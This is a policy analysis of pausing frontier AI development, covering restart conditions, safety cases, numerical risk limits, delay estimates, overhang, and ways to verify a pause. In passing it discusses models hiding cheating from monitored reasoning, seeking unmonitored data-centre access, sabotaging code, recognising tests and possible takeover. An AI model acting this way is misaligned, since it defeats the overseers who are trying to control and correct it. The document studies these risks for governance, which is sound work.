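The assessors would then test models with the safeguards off, to see what someone who stole the weights could do, and again with them on, to see what a customer could do. Anthropic says its misuse filters fell short of a standard, and an assessor would want that standard expressed as a number. If red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, assessors can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 1 percent. At 1 percent, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts would get through about ten times. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attacker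 gets each time, and on whether the company would notice and close the account after the first few hundred failures.

To find out whether the company could keep the new model secure while training it, which testing would not reveal, assessors would hire people to try to steal a harmless file stored in the same way as the model's weights. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points to break-ins at AI companies as evidence that their security is poor. In one, researchers from a security startup got into Anthropic's internal systems in October, though Anthropic said they didn't reach any model weights.

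Training methods deserve the same attention. The AI Futures Project wants companies to disclose whether they have trained their models in ways that make them appear safer than they are. A developer that penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating may end up with a model that cheats without mentioning it. Assessors would need the training records to detect this, because the finished model would look fine.

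Assessors would also ask how the company plans to respond to warning signs. The AI Futures Project gives two examples: a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or staff catch a model trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. For each, the company should be able to name the person who decides what happens next. That person needs the authority to withdraw the model without first having to persuade the head of sales.

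With this evidence, Anthropic would write its safety case. The main claim might be that it can train the next model without the model being stolen or doing serious harm inside the company. Narrower claims would support it, such as that Anthropic's monitors would detect a model sabotaging the company's code. Anthropic would list the evidence and assumptions behind each claim.

A second team would then try to find flaws in the argument. To test the claim about monitors, it could secretly plant 20 acts of sabotage in the code and count how many the monitors detect. If they detect 17, Anthropic would have to explain why missing three is tolerable, or improve the monitors and repeat the test. The team should also look for assumptions that several claims share, such as the assumption that the model didn't recognise when it was being tested.

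The last step is to decide whether to resume work, resume it with conditions, or extend the pause. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so a conditional approval could require Anthropic to stop and test the model at set points. The decision-makers should publish their reasons and the objections they rejected.

In six weeks, reviewers could read a risk report, hired attackers could try to break into the storage, and a second team could test the monitors. That isn't long enough to build another Zero Energy, so a pause of that length would have to rely on tests that already exist. This is a reason to prepare assessments in advance, since assessors would otherwise spend most of the pause getting ready.

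### A limit on risk

Even a very good safety case leaves some risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. In August, the AI Futures Project described how a numerical limit could work. The government would appoint several outside assessors, each with employee-level access, to estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe over a specific future period. It would then take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Any company whose average exceeded the limit would have to change its operations.

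The group derives its limit of roughly 1 percent a month from an example. The example covers the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period would last 18 months. The assessors think the regime could cut the risk of an irreversible AI takeover in that period from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. The group then assumes there are three frontier companies and works backwards to the monthly limit for each.

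The combined risk of about 42 percent is easy to check. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month has a 99 percent chance of passing safely, and the chances are independent, the chance that something goes wrong in at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

To bring the total down to 1 percent, the monthly limit would have to be about one in 5,400.

A monthly limit allows more total risk if development slows down. If the transition takes three years instead of 18 months and every company keeps using its full allowance, there are 108 company-months and the total risk rises to about 66 percent. Slower development should make each month safer, but the limit doesn't require companies to take less risk each month. Regulators would have to lower the monthly limit as the expected transition got longer, or set a limit for the whole transition.

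The aviation limit that the group cites for comparison is one in a billion per flight hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 percent a month is roughly one in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit. An air crash also kills hundreds of people at most, and flying doesn't require people on the ground to accept a risk of extinction.

The figures would also be much less reliable than aviation's. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 4 percent. The average is about 1.6 percent, and the company fails. If an assessor who says 0.5 percent replaces the most worried one, the average falls to 0.4 percent and the company passes easily. The choice of assessors could therefore matter more than anything the company does to its models. Existing reviews offer little practice in estimating risk numerically. The group notes that METR's *Frontier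 Risk Report*, one of the most thorough, gives no numerical estimate.

Like Amodei's thresholds, a risk limit rewards safety directly. A company could meet it by using a safer but less efficient type of model, or by paying for much heavier monitoring.

### The argument against relying on safety cases now

In August, the AI Futures Project called a risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that the limit would need more preparation than the alternatives. By the end of November, Westover had argued on the group's blog that regulators shouldn't currently rely on safety cases.

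Part of the argument is that blocking dangerous deployments isn't enough. Westover imagines a magic box that could predict, without error, whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. A company that followed its predictions could still discover better training methods, and someone without a box could steal them and end up with a dangerous model. Blocking deployments would also make models look less alarming to the public, because companies would have less reason to release them or to try them on tasks where they might misbehave. A promise to stop later, when things become dangerous, also does little to persuade a rival that the company is serious now.

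These are good reasons to widen a safety case. The assessment of Anthropic in the example above would cover theft and the start of training as well as deployment, and Amodei's principles for legislation also apply to training. Westover's other main objection is harder to answer. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let work continue, and Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, but with official approval.

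Westover also warns that safety cases could stop work for too long. An adversary might then build powerful AI first, and people would wait longer for the benefits. The objections can be consistent with each other. If auditors have no settled method, they could err in either direction, and the result may depend on who presses them hardest.

As a stopgap, Westover prefers rules that don't require anyone to judge a model's safety. The rules could bar a company from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cap the compute it uses for that research. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment. This seems like the right first step, but someone will still have to decide when the science is good enough to lift the rules, and will need something like a safety case to do so.

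### How two earlier pauses ended

Two American pauses in other fields show how much the restart condition matters. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that officials expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread through the air. The government encouraged privately funded researchers to stop too, but did not require it. The National Institutes of Health later exempted about half of the projects it had halted.

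The agency also commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits. A federal advisory board drew on it and concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, because a new panel would review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. They never found that the riskiest experiments were safe. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years, and critics complained that officials were sending it too few. In May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again and ordered a new policy.

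The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX ended differently. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane in March 2019. Boeing predicted several times that the plane would soon fly again, but the FAA refused to commit to a date.

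The FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, after 20 months, with a list of conditions that anyone could check. Airlines had to install new software that compared two sensors, change some wiring, retrain their pilots in simulators, and test-fly each plane before it carried passengers. Foreign regulators did their own reviews, and China's airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

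The agency could write such a list because investigators knew why the planes had crashed, but the list covered only the faults they had looked for. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had left out four bolts. New software and better pilot training could not have prevented the blowout.

A pause in AI development would need both tests and review procedures as conditions for resuming work. For weight security and misuse filters, as for the plane's software, assessors can specify a test and see whether the company passes. OpenAI met a condition of this type when it moved Astra to more secure systems before resuming some of the work. Alignment is closer to the virus research, where experts could not agree on how large the danger was and the government settled for a procedure. Anthropic gave both security and alignment as reasons for its delay, so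 it could publish a pass mark for security now and at least say who will review the evidence on alignment and how they will decide.

### Who sets the conditions, and what if nobody meets them?

OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and safeguards, rather than companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Johnson, Amodei similarly suggested in a November essay that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence should have the power to decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei also wants a well-defined process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

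Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. A company that sets its own restart conditions can weaken them when waiting becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its framework. Officials have incentives too, including pressure from the same companies. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the MAX's original certification and did more of the work itself only after two crashes.

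What happens if nobody makes a decision also matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order to stop a model would lapse within 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce found danger again, so a company could gain by handing over its evidence slowly. The MAX, by contrast, stayed grounded until Boeing met the conditions, which gave Boeing a strong incentive to act quickly. Keeping a pause in place until conditions are met gets evidence faster, but it lets an overcautious regulator stop a harmless model for years.

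KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long, because people won't forget about a technology as useful as AI. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees, arguing that rapid progress depends on heavy investment and that a pause would scare investors away, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive AI forward.

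The pauses of the MAX and the virus research both ended, which supports Grace, though neither project needed nearly as much money as AI does. Anthropic's delay is a little evidence of how investors react. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement. But investors might react very differently to a pause with no end date than to a six-week delay. Companies would still have some income if a pause stopped new training but left existing products on sale.

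If Westover is right that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, requiring one before training resumes would amount to a ban for now. Some people want that, but anyone who doesn't should say beforehand what happens if the condition is still unmet after a year. The regulator could allow only smaller models, or require companies to try a type of model that is easier to understand. It could also accept more risk, but then it should publish the new limit and its reasons so that people can object before training restarts.

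## How much time would a pause buy, and could it backfire?

Stopping one activity for six weeks can delay dangerous AI by far less than six weeks. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining until January will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the AI Futures Project thinks its simulation slightly underestimates the effect. Rules that slow research itself could delay them by months, or perhaps a year. Such rules would also cost more, and critics worry that a pause could cause problems later.

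### Why six weeks of waiting is not six weeks of delay

While pretraining is paused, staff can still run small experiments, prepare data and look for ways to train with less compute. Suppose training efficiency triples every year, so the same result takes a third of the compute. During a six-week pause, efficiency would improve by about 14 percent. A training run that would have taken 12 weeks would then take about ten and a half, and the model would arrive about four and a half weeks late instead of six.

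While a training run is paused, its chips can still run experiments or do more reinforcement learning on an existing model. The first really dangerous model may be several generations away, and when it arrives depends mostly on how fast researchers find better methods and how soon new data centres open. Delaying one training run changes neither very much.

A waiting period works differently, because it makes a company do its research with an older model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that the older model is only slightly behind. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) For example, the newest model might make research four times as fast as people working alone, and its predecessor three times as fast. A company that has to use the predecessor for 60 days then does as much research as it would have done in 45 days with the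 newest model, so it loses 15 days. If AI is improving so fast that the figures are ten and four, the company loses 36 of the 60 days.

The wait therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development. The simulated delays are much shorter than the 84 days Häggström gave for six 14-day waits because he assumed that no research would happen during the waits.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

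All the figures in this table are medians from Lifland's December post.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

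Full automation of AI research here means roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. White-collar work is automated later, after more waits, and each wait forgoes more progress because progress is faster by then.

The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are generous because they assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. No law requires such a wait, and Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Developers could avoid the wait by releasing several modest upgrades instead.

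How much time a pause would buy also depends on how fast AI would advance otherwise. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that full automation of AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Before making those forecasts, the group had read METR's study of Anthropic as implying that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the group's simulated forecasts had given that less than a 4 percent chance. The group has several ideas about what went wrong but no firm explanation. A simulation that missed the recent acceleration could also be wrong about how well measures to slow AI would work, so the order of the measures in the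 table is more trustworthy than the number of days.

Gould and Bostock got similar results, finding that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. But they used the same simulation as Lifland, so the agreement is a check on the arithmetic, not independent evidence. They conclude that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not buy the extra "year or two" he hopes for. That seems right for a 60-day wait alone. Amodei would also let an agency lengthen the wait substantially and block models with poor safeguards, but nobody can estimate how much time that would add without knowing how strict the agency would be.

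*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a simpler calculation. It treats time horizons as a product of compute and better algorithms, and assumes that companies find better algorithms by spending compute on experiments. If the growth of compute halves, the growth of time horizons halves too. METR's doubling time would go from 3.6 months to 7.2, and a tenfold increase would take two years instead of one. The calculation also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development through better software alone, which the paper calls contestable. If it can, limiting the supply of chips would buy less time.

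### Rules that would slow research

The strictest option is the AI Futures Project's quick pause, in which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. A company could get around this by letting an outside firm generate training data with its models, then buying the data. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. Any compute that customers didn't use would have to sit idle, even if safety researchers wanted it. The group would like to exempt safety research, but thinks it would be hard to separate from other research at short notice.

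A more permanent rule would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Much research improves both safety and capabilities, so a company could easily label capabilities work as safety work. To discourage this, the group would make companies publish the code and results from the 25 percent. A company that paid to develop a better training method with that compute would then have to share it with its competitors.

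Publication also makes the research harder, because safety researchers learn most from a company's real systems, and the company won't let them use its best code if everyone will see it. The group would allow some redactions, start with 5 percent of compute, and raise the share once the rule seemed to be producing more safety than capability. Even with these measures, the group assumes in its calculations that the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

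That would still be a drastic cut from the 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example. They roughly estimate that their own 15 percent cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AIs doing AI research) by a year. They published quickly and aren't very confident in the details.

The AI Futures Project's other main option is a much longer version of the waiting period, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. At METR's November rate, a nine-month-old model would have a time horizon about 82 percent shorter than the newest model's, compared with about 9 percent shorter for a 14-day-old model. The long lag would also make it harder for a misaligned model to sabotage the research that produces its successor, because the models doing that research would be less capable.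 Customers would often get new models months before a company's own researchers could use them, so the public would see what AI could do before it sped up the next round of research.

A lag needs a clear starting point, since developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights of a checkpoint. The lag starts when the auditor receives the hash. Until it ends, staff may test that checkpoint for safety and continue training it, but they can't use it for other work. The lag would be ten days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents or very long tasks, take time to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one checkpoint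 early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately and a deployment lag to have more effect in the longer term. Leaving politics aside, they would use both.

There is a good case for combining them, because time gained late is probably worth more. The AI Futures Project says that a fixed compute share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but the danger is greatest, and AI can help most with safety research, when models are strong. But nobody knows in advance when that period will begin. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that an early, complete pause might not lengthen the critical period and could even shorten it. It recommends measures that officials can adjust, such as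 a cap that rises at a variable rate.

### A jump when the pause ends

The most common technical objection is that chips and ideas pile up during a pause, and companies then use them all at once. Suppose a government bans large training runs for a year, but companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. If compute and efficiency each triple in that year, the first run after the ban could be nine times as large, in effect, as the last one before it. Without the ban, companies would probably have made the same increase in several steps, and evaluators could have examined a model at each one.

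AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for such a jump. The first is that the restriction ends suddenly or companies find a way around it. The second is that progress can catch up with where it would have been. Both are plausible. A pause imposed by executive order could end with another order, and chips that had been running models for customers could return to training within days.

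Even if AI development caught up completely after a pause, the dangerous model would not arrive earlier than it would have without one, unless companies had bought more chips during the pause than they otherwise would have. But people would lose the intermediate models and any warning signs they might have seen in them. That loss would be serious if the pause achieved nothing else. If companies spent the year securing their model weights and improving their monitors, they would be better prepared for the jump in capabilities.

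Short pauses create only small jumps. On the same assumptions, a six-week pause would store up a gain of about 29 percent. The AI Futures Project worries more about long international agreements, under which unused compute could become "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Governments can reduce the danger by lifting limits gradually, such as by raising a compute cap from 15 percent to 20, then 30, with tests between steps. They can also choose what to restrict. annawang's plan lets training continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would let better algorithms accumulate. A ban on training that still allows research is the worst design on this count, because it gains little time and stores up the most ideas.

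### Losing ground to careless companies

If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may overtake it. At the growth rate METR reports, the time horizons of rivals' models would grow by about 30 percent in six weeks, and some customers would probably switch.

However, critics can't consistently argue both that short pauses buy little time and that they let rivals pull ahead. If a late pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it sets the company back in the race towards them by the same amount. Anthropic may lose sales from its delay, but on Lifland's estimate the delay would do little to help a careless rival reach full automation first. A company that adopted a nine-month lag by itself would be much more likely to fall behind.

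Industry-wide rules mostly remove this problem among the companies they cover. A percentage cap would also keep those companies in roughly the same order, because the company with the most chips could still use the most for research. Such rules need a government, or an agreement that competitors may lawfully make. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation of this kind, but still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms.

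Foreign companies are harder to include. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow down temporarily with little or no overall loss of speed, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, a country's research capacity depends more on how many chips it has to run AI researchers. The US could then use its chips to make up for lost months. That advantage would shrink if export controls failed, and it would not help against a rival that steals a finished model.

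### What waiting would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and make the world much richer. If he is right, a delay would harm people who would otherwise have benefited sooner, even though nobody can yet identify them.

Whether a pause would save lives overall depends on how much it lowers the risk of human extinction, as some rough arithmetic shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a year's pause delays this by a full year, then 6 million people die who would otherwise have been saved. About 8 billion people are alive today, so on a simple count of lives, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,300. Someone who thinks the risk is several percent, and that a year of work could cut it by a tenth, should therefore favor the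 pause, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million should not.

The delay may do less harm than this, since clinical trials and factories take years, and delaying a model by a day doesn't delay every cure by a day. Existing models would also remain available. In Larsen and Dean's example, raising the customers' share of compute from 19 to 70 percent would give hospitals, laboratories and everyone else nearly four times as much. But they would still be running today's models, and some problems may need better ones.

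Amodei makes a similar objection to the pause proposed in 2023, arguing that safety research needs sufficiently capable models. He thinks this objection no longer applies, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. His reasoning is convincing for the next year or so. Models have attacked real companies and can often recognise tests, and researchers have not finished explaining either behaviour.

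If a pause lasted many years, researchers might run out of things to learn from old models, or solve problems that later systems don't have. This is a good argument for waiting periods over training bans. During a waiting period, safety researchers can study the newest model before the company can use it to build the next one.

### Resilience instead of a slowdown

Some critics reject the premise that AI will soon escape its developers' control. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. They favour making society more resilient, so that it can withstand attacks and accidents whichever AI system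 causes them. In their view, policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands reduce resilience by creating single points of failure.

In a later note about Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, Narayanan gives two reasons to doubt that automation will lead to an explosion. First, many software companies now have AI write almost all their code, yet they still need people, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. Second, individual scientists have become more productive while scientific progress as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could make that worse if everyone gets similar ideas from similar models. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the parts of a job that are too hard to specify as a task, and expects those parts to limit the overall speed.

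The evidence since the summer challenges this view. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic covers the pace of research and development, not just the amount of code, and it surprised even the AI Futures Project. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it, and faster research at one company is very different from change in the wider economy. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction in which people expect AI to go from the speed and scale they expect. Someone can accept that AI will increasingly build AI without accepting that it will transform the world within a few years.

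Narayanan has also left room for being wrong. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The note on Anthropic goes further by warning that a closed loop of AI building AI could remove the human bottleneck, which it welcomes as a way of keeping control, and by calling that loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds.

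In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found it hard to see a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. Requiring companies to wait before using their newest models for AI research may be one. If AI barely speeds up research, the wait hardly slows a company down. For example, if the newest model makes research 1.2 times as fast and the older one makes it 1.15 times as fast, a 60-day wait sets the company back two and a half days. If AI speeds up research tenfold, the same rule slows the company down substantially.

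Resilience and delay can also support each other. Software companies need time to fix the flaws that AI finds, and hospitals and power companies need time to install the fixes. Resilience helps less against an AI system that people can no longer switch off, because resilience relies on being able to recover and try again.

A total stop is much harder to justify to a sceptic. It would require companies to put all their compute into serving customers, so they would give up the same research whether or not self-improvement was close. The case for it therefore depends on the forecast that full automation is only about a year away, which the forecasters have just had to revise sharply.

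## How could outsiders check that a pause was being kept?

Companies and governments are unlikely to keep to a pause for long if they suspect that their rivals are breaking it. Outsiders would need to check that nobody is doing a forbidden training run, that companies use their compute for the purposes they declare, and that nobody uses new models for barred research.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at RAND, list four things inspectors would have to confirm: that declared models came from the declared training, that those models meet the rules, that known data centres do only declared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The weakest of these checks largely determines how well the whole system works. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden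 data centre, a cheat who uses a hidden one has an 80 percent chance of escaping detection.

Testing a company's public products would add little, because the company could stop releasing models while it trained or used a stronger one in private. The other methods follow, in order from least to most demanding for the company.

| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Does it exist today? |
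|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | What the company claims to have stopped | Only what the company chooses | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | That someone saw a violation | Whatever that person knows | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether plans, systems and staff accounts fit the claim | Unreleased models, research methods and plans | First arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
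| Audited compute records | How much compute went to each kind of work | How the company divides its compute | Proposed |
| Attestation and cryptographic proofs | That particular chips ran particular code | Very little, if they work | Some components, but no full system |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the chips' activity fits the declared work | Code and customers' data, unless the analysis is confidential | Not for this purpose |
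| Chip tracking and inspections | Where chips are and whether they are on | Locations and layouts of data centres | Cameras and fences, but no joint monitoring |

### Statements and whistleblowers

Most of what the public knows about the pauses of 2026 comes from the companies that paused. Their statements carry some weight. Anthropic, for example, is now publicly traded, so investors could sue over a false claim about a delayed training run, but someone would first need evidence that the claim was false.

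Employees are well placed to report violations of a pause. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a secret training run, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If only ten people know, it is below 10 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence one another. As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people may know about each project, which would make whistleblowers a less reliable check.

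The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce its compute rules on US companies if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors too. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report dangers, but it might not protect someone who reported only a broken promise to pause.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable. Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit, studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives one reason to embed evaluators: the Hugging Face attack arose so early in development that nobody could have caught it by testing a finished model.

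Anthropic made its first arrangements this autumn. On September 18, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead a team to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. On October 15, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) added that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

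Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its September announcement that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can redact confidential information, and it did so heavily in METR's November assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

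Redactions would be less of a problem in checking a pause. METR could say whether Anthropic had started a pretraining run since November 30 without revealing how the company trains its models. An evaluator who had seen the autumn schedule could also say whether Anthropic had a run to delay. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but they would no longer have to rely on the company alone.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations, although AI companies also give it free use of their models. It doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. In August, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

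Accenture's position is more awkward because it has a business relationship with Anthropic to lose if it publishes an unwelcome report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but no such fund exists yet.

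Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. In the United States, the law gives supervisors their access, so a bank can't tell them to leave. They can also order the bank to change its practices. Banks fund much of this supervision through compulsory fees, so examiners can stay independent even when the industry pays for their work, if the company can't dismiss them.

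METR has none of these powers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its authority, and that it isn't meaningfully independent. To support the last point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

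Anthropic could end the arrangement, but expelling METR during a pause would be an obvious warning sign. The more likely problem is that METR stays and six people miss something. A legal duty to admit evaluators, which Amodei supports, would secure their access but wouldn't give them more staff. Legal powers don't guarantee action either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. METR has the advantage of being more open than bank supervisors, who keep most of their findings confidential.

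OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

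METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. An evaluator with access to only one run can't confirm that there are no others. To check a pause, evaluators would need access to the company's whole schedule and all its computers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around specific claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. A claim such as "we have trained no model above this amount of compute since this date" would suit that method.

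Wider access also gives spies another place to look for secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. METR had two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

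### Compute records

Six evaluators can't watch every chip. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips depends on audited records of how companies use their compute. Even a waiting period, which doesn't mention compute, needs these records, because a company could do the barred research on unmonitored chips.

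In the record-keeping system Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log every job in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), along with details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the data. An independent auditor would check the log, and the company would publish the share of compute that went to each activity.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the log, including idle time, adds up to only 69 million, the auditor would ask the company to explain the missing 3 million, which is equivalent to about 4,200 chips running all month.

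Larsen and Dean think basic logging would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to misreport. With extra measures, they believe auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company with 100,000 chips could have 6,000 unaccounted for, which is too few for a frontier pretraining run but plenty for research experiments. At a company with a million chips, it would be 60,000, enough for a sizeable training run. Auditors would therefore have to become more precise as companies grew.

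The records would also reveal what a company is working on. Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material it can't share publicly. Companies may be more willing to show an auditor the details and publish only broad totals. The AI Futures Project reported in August that many companies had begun sharing such information with METR.

### Proofs, sensors and inspections

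An auditor also has to know that the log matches what the chips did. With attestation, a secure part of a chip signs a record of the code the chip runs, and an auditor can check the signature. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method that could let a company prove a statement about a computation, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or the data.

Another method is for a company to save copies of a model throughout training, so that a verifier can rerun randomly chosen stretches and see whether the results match. If 5 percent of the stretches were misreported, rerunning 60 of them would expose at least one about 95 percent of the time.

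The AI Futures Project thinks software-based proofs would be hard for a company to defeat, but that embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough for domestic rules. The technology isn't ready for more demanding uses. Baker and colleagues note that AI chips commonly have some of the necessary security features, but they also list unsolved technical problems and warn that owners may need to replace insecure chips.

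Verifiers could instead attach devices outside the chips. A network tap would copy the data that chips exchange, so that verifiers could compare it with the declared work. When thousands of chips train a large model, they exchange data constantly, so their traffic should look quite different from that of chips answering separate customers. Power meters would provide a rougher check by estimating how much computing a data centre had done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that such estimates are difficult where a data centre mixes older chips with newer, more efficient ones.

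Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but network taps could expose a company's code and its customers' messages. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the data from the taps on small computer clusters that both sides have secured. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, because their memories could be wiped after the inspection.

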